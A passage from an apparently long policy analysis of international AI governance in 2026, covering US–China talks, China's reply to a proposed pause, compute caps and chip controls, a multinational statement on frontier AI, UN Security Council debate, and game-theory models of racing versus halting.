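The White House announced the same two measures but called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". It claimed that the leaders had agreed on that term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's list uses "AI" throughout, and the talks are about AI in general despite the American name.

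Neither government announced any limit on development. Trump had said before the summit that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", and during Xi's visit he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's position even with Xi's. But Xi risked little by calling for human control while Trump was refusing new rules, so the contrast doesn't show that Xi would have accepted a limit.

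The United States proposed the incident channel, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised it with Vice Premier He Lifeng. At a briefing on September 28, a reporter suggested that the result reflected Washington's narrow focus on safety alerts more than China's broader programme, and asked whether Beijing was changing its position. Guo Jiakun, another ministry spokesman, replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI.

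The channel's value depends on details the two governments had not announced. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed several in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November US–China AI dialogue will discuss"). Officials would have to agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if a country doesn't report. Even a strict version would fall far short of verifying a pause, because each government would report after something had gone wrong, and inspectors would need to find out what data centres were doing before that.

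Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump") (杨 and 王, 2026), reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it doesn't mention a military agreement.

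If Bessent's description is accurate, the agreement extends one from November 2024, in which Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* called that the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries up to then. Both agreements restrict how armies use AI, so an army could comply while its suppliers trained ever more capable models.

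### The reply to Amodei's proposal

In a brief answer on December 8, Mao said it was important to develop AI for people's benefit, to "calibrate regulation and governance", and to improve safeguards quickly so that people don't lose control of the technology (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on December 8, 2026*, 2026). She added that AI governance requires "true multilateralism" and that China supports work at the UN and elsewhere towards a global framework based on "broad-based consensus".

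None of this commits China to slowing down. Calibrating regulation can mean loosening or tightening it. Yicai's *中方是否支持各国协作讨论暂停AI开发的有关机制？* (2026) gives the Chinese version, in which Mao speaks of judging the extent of regulation precisely. That is as much a warning against excessive rules as a call for more. A government could also claim to be strengthening safeguards while training larger models.

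Her reference to multilateralism is more informative because it suggests what China would object to. Three weeks earlier, when a reporter asked her about an AI supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries, she replied that countries should not form closed and exclusive circles (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). Chinese officials would probably see Amodei's September plan, in which democratic countries coordinate first, as such a circle, even if China could join later.

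A requirement for broad consensus could also delay a pause for years. Only a few countries have companies that train frontier models, so a pause could begin with an agreement among those countries. If the agreement first needed support from most UN members, governments with no frontier developers could hold it up over unrelated demands, such as access to technology.

In the same briefing, Mao answered a question about the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, which China has not joined. She said China had always advocated "complete prohibition" of these weapons, but that disarmament should proceed step by step and take account of international security. China has supported a ban in principle for decades while keeping its arsenal, and it could take the same position on dangerous AI.

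China's tone was more hostile in September. After Amodei, Altman and Musk called for a slowdown, Guo warned that fear-mongering and confrontation would hamper good AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The December reply contained no such criticism, but it also addressed a different proposal. In September, Amodei had called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger and asked Washington to keep restricting chip sales, and The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) presents the ministry's response as an objection to those restrictions. In December, he described a pause that China would join. The reply may have been softer only because Amodei was inviting China to take part rather than accusing it.

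### How chip controls affect the appeal of a cap

The United States restricts exports of its best AI chips to China. In November, Bessent said that the most advanced chip China could buy, with a licence, was Nvidia's second-tier H200. Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to develop their own chips, which he thought were "probably many years behind". Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again, including on Chinese companies that rent computing power in data centres abroad.

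Chinese officials don't seem to have published a view on compute caps, so their likely reaction has to be inferred from China's position. Brookings, an American think tank, lists how chip controls relate to the AI dialogue among the issues the US and Chinese governments still have to address. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai describe advanced chips as a critical foundation for AI and report that Chinese observers closely followed talks on export controls around the May summit.

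Suppose the largest American training runs use 10^26 operations and the largest Chinese ones 10^25. The effect on China would depend on the type of limit:

| Limit | Effect on American developers | Effect on Chinese developers | Gap in largest runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries stop at their current level | No larger runs | No larger runs | Stays at 10 times |
| Cap at 10^26 | No larger runs | Can grow tenfold | Can close |
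| Cap at 10^25 | Must cut their largest runs by 90% | No larger runs | Closes immediately |

An AI pause would preserve a disadvantage that Beijing partly blames on American export controls. A compute cap would constrain the leading country more, at least at first. Chinese leaders might therefore prefer a cap to a pause, though many Western campaigners treat the two as nearly the same request.

A cap on individual training runs would still leave American companies with more chips than Chinese companies for experiments and for serving customers. That would be a large advantage, since AI research depends heavily on compute. Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask for an end to export controls as part of a deal, but American negotiators would worry that China might keep the chips and leave the agreement.

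Chinese leaders have a reason to wait and negotiate from a stronger position if they expect their own chips to catch up within a few years, but a cap is more attractive now if they expect to fall further behind. Tighter American export controls could make a cap more attractive by widening the gap, or less attractive by convincing them that Washington would use any agreement to preserve it.

### Scientists and advisers who want stronger limits

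Some respected Chinese scientists want much more than their government has offered. Andrew Yao, the Turing Award winner who later signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, met Western colleagues in Beijing in March 2024 and signed a list of red lines for AI. One of them was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. A law based on this could restrict automated AI research, a major concern of the American company heads.

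Yao has access to the top of the government. Xi wrote to him personally in 2024, though mainly to praise his work in education and research. Xue Lan, the State Council adviser, had a more direct role in policy. He headed the national expert committee that published China's eight AI governance principles in 2019, including the principle that AI should be safe and controllable. Advisers like Xue have helped choose the terms the government uses to discuss AI, but there is no public evidence that any of them has persuaded it to consider a cap or a pause.

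Other Chinese experts want more modest cooperation. Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University, argued in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two countries should cooperate in practical ways while competing. Xiao called it remarkable that they had gone more than two years without an official AI dialogue.

Outsiders can't easily measure how much influence any of these people have. Chinese leaders rarely publish the advice they receive, and an expert who writes in state media may be testing an idea for officials or only expressing a permitted opinion.

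### Would China join a pause?

American opponents of a pause often say that China would never join one. The best evidence for this is that the Chinese government supports expanding computing power, wants AI used throughout the economy, and is trying to replace American chips. China has also long refused to join American–Russian limits on nuclear weapons because its own arsenal is much smaller, and it could make a similar argument about compute.

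China might still agree to a pause. It announced an end to its nuclear tests in 1996 and signed a treaty banning them, though only after completing a final series of tests, which shows that it can accept a halt to a strategic programme. On December 8, its officials also had an easy opportunity to reject a global pause and didn't take it.

Some supporters of a treaty claim the opposite, that China is only waiting to be asked. They can point to Xi's calls for human control, China's agreement to the dialogue, and Yuyuan Tantian's report that the prospects for cooperation had improved within a few months. Trump apparently didn't ask Xi for a pause in September, so the Chinese government has never had to answer a formal American proposal.

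However, China's willingness to talk about AI is weak evidence that it would agree to stop developing it. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* observes that Beijing seemed to treat the 2024 AI talks in Geneva partly as a way to stabilise relations with Washington, much like past talks on climate. Brookings adds that the United States sent technical experts to that meeting, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. China may therefore value the new dialogue even if it never leads to a limit on AI.

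The December reply also counts against the idea that China is eager to join. If China were only waiting to be asked, Mao could have said it was willing to discuss a verifiable pause, without committing to one. She didn't, but she was answering a reporter rather than a diplomatic offer, and a spokeswoman would be unlikely to announce such a major policy change that way.

The evidence is consistent with China being willing to negotiate about AI safety but either undecided about accepting limits or keeping its decision private. The United States could learn more by proposing a specific agreement, with a duration, inspections in both countries and terms for chip exports. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, but neither government has announced such a proposal.

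## The 21-country statement, the European Union and the United Nations

On September 22, 2026, the Dutch government published a statement in which leaders or ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for stronger control of frontier AI. They asked for safety testing, common standards and perhaps a new international body, but not for a pause, a compute cap or a ban on superintelligence. No national government seems to have officially endorsed any of those three measures, although France has come close to endorsing a slowdown.

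### What the statement asks for

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, started the appeal after the company heads' warnings. Støre had been phoning colleagues abroad about AI. He told the Norwegian news agency NTB that "we would have stepped in" if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products (*KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026).

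The full text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests:

| Request | Who would act | Place on the ladder | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety protocols with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation | Companies | Mandatory testing | Who enforces the tests, and what happens if a model fails |
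| Common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents | Governments and regional organisations | Mostly transparency | Which incidents count as serious |
| Explore an international institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds | UN member states | Below a conditional pause | Where the thresholds lie, and what states do when they meet |

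The leaders' firmest request is for testing, but they addressed it to companies and did not promise laws to enforce it. A company could test every model and decide for itself whether the results were good enough.

The proposed institution is the part of the statement closest to a conditional pause. Such a pause needs a threshold, a way to check whether a developer has reached it, and an agreement to stop at that point. The leaders mentioned thresholds and verification but not stopping. If states met after a developer crossed a threshold, they might order a halt or only issue another statement.

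The thresholds would also concern capabilities, not compute, so states would usually be meeting about a model that already existed.

An earlier attempt to agree on thresholds isn't encouraging. In May 2024, 27 governments and the EU promised to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. More than two years later, they don't seem to have agreed on any.

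### Who signed and who didn't

The statement had 22 signatories when Stubb's office released it on September 21. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) puts the number of countries at 20:

- **EU members:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain
- **Other European countries and Türkiye:** Iceland, Moldova, Norway and Türkiye
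- **Asia and the Gulf:** Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates
- **Africa:** Kenya and South Africa
- **Elsewhere:** Australia and Canada

Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission, but 19 of the EU's 27 members were not on this first list. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the next day, so one more had apparently joined.

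The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the statement. None of them seems to have given a reason, though their other statements contain some clues. The United States opposes new global institutions for AI, so it was very unlikely to accept the third request.

Britain, France and Japan probably had no deep objection to the statement's content, because in November they signed a declaration that cites it as groundwork for cooperation. They may have preferred initiatives of their own. France was about to chair a UN Security Council meeting on AI, and Andy Burnham wanted to broker a global agreement when Britain leads the G20 in 2027.

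That week, China's ambassador to the UN warned against countries forming a technological "clique". Beijing may have seen a text launched by two NATO members that way. India's reasons are harder to guess.

### Guterres's appeal and the Security Council meeting

World leaders were in New York that week for the UN General Assembly. AI came up in 128 of their 194 speeches, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

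António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged leaders to regulate AI in his last address to the Assembly (Slodkowski, 2026, *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*). He has warned that AI's power is "racing ahead of our ability to understand its full consequences" (Moyo, 2026, *UN chief warns about 'killer robots' amid AI debate*).

On September 16, Guterres had said that voluntary pauses will fail if they are isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). If AI development should slow when the risks become too great, he said, "we need more than good intentions". He was arguing for verification and not quite endorsing a slowdown, and he can't commit the UN's members to one.

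On September 23 France convened the Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, spoke along with three company heads. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reports that Bengio called for licensing of frontier AI. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes the speakers' other requests:

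- **Bengio** wanted a common definition of AI incidents, a shared reporting system, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.
- **Sam Altman of OpenAI** wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks. He said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe.
- **Dario Amodei of Anthropic** wanted a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, ways for states to verify commitments, and common tests for loss of control.
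- **Clément Delangue of Hugging Face** wanted companies to share full records of what their AI agents do. He also warned against letting frightening stories about AI drive decisions.

None of them appears to have asked for a pause. Amodei had called for slower development 11 days earlier, but the areas he proposed for cooperation did not include a limit on speed. Altman's condition would be the most restrictive if a government enforced it, since a company without the evidence would have to stop. Bengio's licences could also halt development, but only if companies needed them before training, not just before release.

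Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". The governments at the meeting disagreed about who should make those decisions. The positions below come from ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) and Xinhua's Chinese-language report.

| Country | Speaker | Position |
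|---|---|---|
| France | Jean-Noël Barrot, foreign minister | AI capabilities must develop no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks |
| Britain | Ed Miliband, foreign secretary | One set of global standards, with AI at the heart of the British G20 presidency |
| United States | Michael Kratsios, White House science adviser | Worries about control are "not a reason to pause" development or create new global governance |
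| China | Fu Cong, UN ambassador | Equal weight for development and security, and freedom for each country to choose its AI technology |
| Russia | Alexander Lepkin (Xinhua's spelling transliterated), deputy UN ambassador | Each state should decide its own controls, and dialogue should proceed by consensus |

The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) says that China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN. That makes the United States the clearest opponent of a global body, although Russia's insistence on national controls would also leave such a body with few responsibilities.

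The Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member. A resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. After Kratsios's speech, the United States looks very likely to veto any mandatory pause while Trump is president.

### What governments have agreed since

The most detailed agreement was the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed on November 9. The governments were Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google, Meta or SpaceX.

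The declaration is unusual because it mentions pauses. Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down a model, "including during training and internal use", and the declaration gives "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns" as examples. This goes further than the emergency shutdown clause that the British Parliament left out of its cyber security bill, because that clause might not have covered a model still in testing. But a pause would apply to one model, and the company could keep developing more capable ones. The signatories also did not agree on when a company would have to pause a model, so it could install the mechanism and never use it.

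The text is weaker than the September statement on other points. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", rather than accept mandatory testing before release. The signatories will explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for sharing information would help, rather than set up an international institution. They also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which could become binding regulation if governments pass laws to enforce it. The companies might not have signed a text with stronger wording.

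Three days later, Britain and Norway agreed to work together more closely on AI. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists compute as an area for cooperation, alongside defence, AI security and international governance. The Security Council discussed AI again on November 24, this time focusing on its use in war. According to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), Guterres said that "killer robots must have no place in our future".

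The G7 and G20 have done less. The Paris Declaration credits a G7 meeting on AI in Evian with some of the groundwork, but there seem to be no reports of either group agreeing to slow AI development. The United States hosts the G20 summit in December, so the British presidency offers a better chance of an agreement.

### The European Union's position

The EU already has binding rules for general-purpose models above a compute threshold. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. If a model poses a serious systemic risk, the Commission can also make the developer restrict, withdraw or recall it in the EU, but it can't stop the developer from training a larger model elsewhere.

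Before the security incidents of 2026, the EU was moving towards lighter rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, by up to 16 months. Parts of the law have since been delayed or softened. The high-risk requirements concern how organisations use AI, so postponing them doesn't remove the duties on frontier developers. But the proposal suggests the Commission was then more worried about burdening European companies than about acting too slowly.

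Von der Leyen pledged in September 2026 to curtail AI. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) questions whether the EU could do it. "Curtailing" could mean anything from stricter tests to a halt, and there seem to be no reports of the Commission endorsing a pause. The joint statement she signed a few days later supports the milder interpretation.

The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten wants EU AI talks at UN* (2026) reports that Rob Jetten sought a coalition of European countries to speed up work on international rules. But according to NL Digital Government, his government also wants the Netherlands to become more competitive in AI and less dependent on other countries.

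Those aims can conflict. When Washington restricted access to Anthropic's models in June, the European AI Forum, an industry group, complained in *No surprise, no wake-up call* (2026) that Europe was not developing frontier models at the scale it needed. A government that accepts this argument will want European companies to train larger models, but a compute cap might forbid that before the companies had caught up.

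### Which governments have come nearest

France has come closest to endorsing a slowdown, with its principle that capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to control the risks. Under that principle, developers would have to wait whenever safety research fell behind. Barrot called for common rules under the UN but doesn't appear to have proposed a limit on the pace of development or a way to enforce one. France also either left the principle out of the declaration it hosted in November or failed to persuade the others to include it.

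The signatories of the September statement came closest to calling for a conditional pause when they asked for an institution that would "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Anyone who wanted a halt could propose one at such a meeting. But the request doesn't show that the signatories support a halt, because a government that only wanted better information could have signed the same statement.

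California has gone further on automated AI research than any of these national governments. Its official recommendations include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, and unlike most of the signatories, it is home to several of the companies that such a cap would restrict.

### What countries without frontier companies can do

None of the 20 countries on the first list has a company that trains the world's most capable models, so a ban by any of them on training runs above 10^26 operations would not stop any frontier project. They can adopt recommendations in the General Assembly, but these don't bind the United States or China. A treaty among themselves would have the same weakness as the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

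They have more influence as customers. The EU has about 450 million people, and a company that wants to sell to them has to follow European rules. If many countries required the same tests, testing every model once would probably cost a developer less than giving up all those markets. This influence would work much less well for a pause, because Europeans could lose access to a model while its developer carried on elsewhere.

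Some of these countries also control things that frontier developers need. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands already restricts their export to China. If it banned all exports of the machines, chipmakers could still use the ones they have, but the world's computing power would grow more slowly in later years. The Netherlands would lose one of its most valuable industries, and because the machines contain American parts, the United States could easily retaliate.

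Countries that host large data centres could inspect them or limit the training runs inside them. A developer could usually move a run elsewhere, so this would work best if the main host countries acted together. If the United States and China ever accepted a compute cap, inspectors would also need access to data centres in other countries, or developers could evade the cap by training abroad.

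## Why public support has not moved governments

No single explanation fits every country. Low salience fits the most cases, because politicians have rarely lost votes by ignoring majorities who want limits on AI. Fear of China helps explain why the US government refuses a slowdown, but it explains the British government's position much less well. Several explanations can be true at once, so it matters what each one predicts.

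| Explanation | How it would work | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Soft opinion | People who tell pollsters they want a pause would settle for less | Governments adopt the milder rules that voters prefer |
| Low salience | Few people vote on AI, so ignoring them is cheap | Limits pass where voters care a lot or decide directly |
| Fear of a rival | A country that stops alone loses its lead | Leaders welcome a deal that binds the rival, and countries with no lead are freer to stop |
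| Economic dependence | Growth and share prices rely on AI investment | The places that gain most from AI resist limits most |
| Lobbying | Companies persuade or reward officials | Governments refuse what companies oppose and grant what they request |
| Verification | Nobody can check that others have stopped | Governments accept limits they can check, and pay for better ways of checking |
| Low expectations | People who expect nothing from government don't press it | People act where they think they can win |

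### Is there a gap to explain?

Perhaps governments are already doing roughly what voters want. When offered both options, two-thirds of American voters preferred guardrails to a ban on more powerful AI. The EU requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them, California has a frontier safety law, and six companies have signed an accord with the White House. On this view, the gap between public opinion and policy appears only in polls that don't offer guardrails as an option.

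That account is mostly right about a ban and describes the EU fairly well, but it describes Washington poorly. Basu describes the accord as formalising industry self-regulation, whereas the guardrails in the poll were binding rules for companies. In Annenberg's summer survey, 68% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Britain has no AI law either, although 82% of Britons supported mandatory testing.

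Weakly held public opinion can therefore explain why no government has banned more powerful AI, but not why the US and UK haven't passed the testing laws that voters much prefer.

### When public opinion changes policy

Political scientists disagree about how much influence ordinary voters have on policy. Martin Gilens compared public support for 1,779 proposed US policies between 1981 and 2002 with whether the government adopted each one within four years. When rich and poor Americans disagreed by more than 10 percentage points, policy tended to follow the rich and seemed "virtually unrelated" to what people on low and middle incomes wanted. Gilens and Benjamin Page reached a similar conclusion in 2014 after adding the positions of interest groups. If they are right, majority support for an AI pause would have little influence unless affluent people or organised interests shared it.

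*How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns, 2026) argues that this result comes from looking only at policies on which income groups disagreed. Proposals that the affluent liked more than the poor did were more likely to pass on average, and support from the poor was necessarily lower among them. Mixing them with proposals that the poor liked more can hide the fact that, within each set, proposals with more support from the poor were more likely to pass. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. When Enns analysed the public as a whole, policy followed its preferences, even after allowing for business and other interest groups.

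The "affluent" in these studies were also less rich than the word suggests. They stood at the 90th income percentile, which in 2022 meant a family income of about $155,000, or what two teachers might earn in Bakersfield, California. Their preferences correlated at 0.94 with those of middle-income people. In an earlier exchange, Enns (2015) calculated in *Reconsidering the Middle* that giving middle-income Americans the same success rate as the affluent would have changed only about 20 outcomes, or 1.1% of the proposals. Gilens objected in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that people who get their way only when the affluent happen to agree with them don't have real influence.

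Neither side's data can measure the influence of billionaires, which Enns thinks is probably excessive. This seriously limits how well the data apply to AI, where a few investors and executives fund most of the industry's political activity. Enns also works for Verasight, the survey firm that found 67% support for a pause, but that is no reason to doubt the statistical argument.

Both sides would expect many popular proposals to fail. Gilens and Page found that when 80% of Americans favoured a change, they got it only about 43% of the time, so it is not unusual that a pause with 67% support hasn't become law. Gilens also allowed four years for each proposal to be adopted, and Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill only in September 2026.

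Governments are more likely to follow public opinion when an issue is salient. The sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed the research in 2003 and concluded that opinion has a substantial effect on policy, and a larger one on issues people care about. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips found in 2012 that policies in American states matched majority opinion only about half the time, and that salience was one of the main influences on whether they did.

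The AI cases fit this pattern well. Hardly any Americans named AI as the issue that drove their vote in the midterms, and Congress has not passed a limit. Data centres matter more to the people who live near them, and opponents have won nearly all the local ballot measures and secured a moratorium in New York.

But low salience lets politicians either refuse or agree to a pause without losing many votes, so something else must make governments want to refuse.

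### The nuclear freeze of the 1980s

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze had similar support in polls and far more organised supporters, but it didn't get a freeze. It began in 1980 with a call for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* reports that polls in 1983 found an average of 72% in favour and 20% opposed. Nearly a million people marched in New York in June 1982. That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, covering about a third of the electorate, and voters approved it in nine of them.

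In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a nuclear freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. The resolution was non-binding, and Reagan's supporters had amended it so that a freeze would lapse unless arms reductions followed within a set time, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*. Reagan still rejected it, saying in a statement kept by the Reagan Library (1983) that an immediate freeze would prevent the balance of arms the resolution called for. The Republican-controlled Senate defeated a similar resolution. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, but Reagan won re-election.

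The White House also helped draft an alternative that used the word "freeze" but put no restraint on new weapons until the two countries had agreed to reduce their arsenals to equal levels. Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control* reports that the alternative had 61 Senate sponsors. A senator could therefore support a "freeze" and new missiles for Europe at the same time. Politicians can use the AI accord in a similar way, citing it as action on superintelligence although it limits nobody's training.

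Wittner thinks the campaign eventually succeeded. Reagan began saying in April 1982 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and in 1983 he talked privately of proposing to eliminate all nuclear weapons. By Wittner's account, both countries had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons by the early 1990s. Reagan's language changed soon after senators introduced the resolution, so public pressure is a plausible cause. But the later agreements depended heavily on Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, and on the Soviet Union's decline. Wittner may give protesters too much credit, since he is drawing a lesson for today's campaigners.

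The nuclear freeze campaign shows that strong public concern can win a House vote but may not persuade a president who thinks the policy would help a rival country. Supporters of an AI pause are still far from winning even a House vote. At least five members of Congress have backed a pause or a ban, and far fewer than a million people have marched for one.

### Fear of losing to a rival

In Washington, opponents of a slowdown mention China more than anything else. The argument has some force because the United States has a lead to lose, but it doesn't explain why American leaders haven't been keen on a deal that would bind China too. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) describes Trump turning down such cooperation in early October, shortly after Xi's visit. He may not trust China to keep a promise, or he may think the danger is too small to justify a deal.

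Fear of losing to China explains Britain's position less well. If Britain banned the training of frontier models, China would gain little directly, because American companies do most of that work outside China. British ministers rarely cite China as their reason for refusing a ban, and talk instead about growth and about regulating AI where people use it. They may also fear losing investment to an ally, since Google DeepMind's jobs could move to the United States.

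The 20 countries that first signed the September statement on frontier AI have no lead in AI to lose, yet none has called for a pause. They may see little point in asking for something only the United States and China could deliver.

### How the estimated danger changes the choice

A simple game shows how fear of a rival interacts with fear of catastrophe. Two equally matched states each choose to race or to halt. A state that races alone takes the lead, which is worth 10, and the other gets 0. Each gets 5 if both race and 3 if both halt. Each state loses 100 in a catastrophe, which has probability *p* if both race and half of *p* if only one does. These numbers are invented, so only the pattern matters.

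Each state can expect 5 − 100*p* if both race. If only one races, it can expect 10 − 50*p* and the other −50*p*.

| Value of *p* | Both race | One races | Both halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 each | 9.5 for the racer, −0.5 for the other | 3 each |
| 5% | 0 each | 7.5 for the racer, −2.5 for the other | 3 each |
| 20% | −15 each | 0 for the racer, −10 for the other | 3 each |

At 1%, both states prefer an even race to a joint halt, so neither wants a treaty. At 5%, both prefer a joint halt, but each could get 7.5 instead of 3 by cheating. If one state expects the other to race, it also does better by racing (0) than by halting alone (−2.5). This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states race although both would be better off if both stopped. At 20%, halting is best whatever the other state does, because even halting alone (−10) is better than joining the race.

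With these payoffs, a joint halt is better than a joint race once *p* passes 2%, and above 14%, halting is best whatever the rival does. Two people who agree about everything except *p* can recommend opposite policies. An official who puts it at 1% will expect a pause to give China an advantage. A scientist who puts it at 20% will want to stop without waiting for China, as the Sanders–Casar bill would. Amodei's position, that he would support a pause only if it were verifiable and included China, makes most sense when *p* is between 2% and 14%. Neither the official nor the scientist has to be corrupt or careless, and nobody has a reliable way to measure *p*.

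People can also disagree about the payoffs. Suppose falling behind has a payoff of −20 instead of 0, because each state expects the winner to dominate it. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, each state would then halt if it trusted the other to halt (a payoff of 3 rather than 0), but race if it didn't (−15 rather than −30). An official who fears Chinese domination could therefore agree that the risk of catastrophe is high and still refuse to stop first.

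Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a more detailed model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and similarly argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. They assume a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing, based on surveys of AI researchers. They vary the size of the leader's advantage, how much the winner takes, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning safely.

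Take two equal states in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty about the technology. The paper's formulas then give these results:

| Cost of catastrophe, relative to a safe win | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Less than about 1.6 times | Both race |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 times | Both pause if they trust each other, and otherwise both race |
| More than about 8.9 times | Both pause, whatever they expect of each other |

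In the simple game, a catastrophe is 10 times as bad as leading is good. At a 15% risk of catastrophe, stopping is then the best choice in both models, whatever the rival does.

Two things weaken the paper's case for an actual ban. When both states in the model pause, one of them still wins, but safely. This resembles very careful development more than the ban the paper has in mind, under which nobody would win, so the model makes a ban look more attractive than it would be. In the model, the leading state is also usually more willing to pause than the trailing one, which is tempted to cut corners to catch up. But the United States leads, and its government has been the clearest in refusing.

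The model could still fit that refusal if American officials think a catastrophe is unlikely or not very damaging. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously, but most of their evidence of official action comes from 2023 and 2024, including the Biden executive order that Trump later revoked. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

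A further complication is what the paper calls "nested games". A president is also competing in the next election, and may reject a pause that would serve the country over 20 years because it would hurt the economy this year.

### Whether verification is the real obstacle

In the 5% case, inspections could make a joint halt stable. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability *q*, and the other state then resumes racing, which leaves both with 0. Cheating is then worth 7.5 × (1 − *q*) on average, which is less than the 3 from keeping the agreement if *q* exceeds 60%. In the 1% case, even perfect inspections would change nothing, because neither state wants the deal.

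Roussel and colleagues leave verification out of their model and acknowledge that a lack of verification could prevent a moratorium even if both states wanted one. Verification is a real problem, especially if better AI methods keep reducing the compute that dangerous abilities require.

Governments' behaviour suggests that the difficulty of verifying a pause isn't their main reason for refusing one. The US and UK governments have also declined to make AI testing mandatory at home, a rule they could enforce without inspecting other countries' data centres. A government that wanted a pause and lacked only the means of verification would presumably pay to develop them. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support that kind of work, and there seem to be no reports that it has agreed.

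Verification may matter more to the Chinese government, which would have to let foreign inspectors into data centres without knowing whether the United States would lift its chip controls in return. China's public statements don't show whether this concern is holding it back.

### How much of the economy depends on AI

The U.S. government raised its estimate of annualized economic growth in the third quarter of 2026 from 3.4% to 4.3%, partly because of stronger investment in AI and software (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). A president who agreed to a halt would risk one of the main sources of that growth.

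AI probably accounts for about a third of US growth, though the share depends on what economists count. Knightley (2026), in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, an analysis for the bank ING, compares several measures for the second quarter:

| What counts as technology investment | Share of US growth over the year |
|---|---|
| All information-processing equipment, software and data centres | 50% |
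| Computers and software only | 44% |
| Computers, software and data centres, less net imports of computers and chips | 36% |

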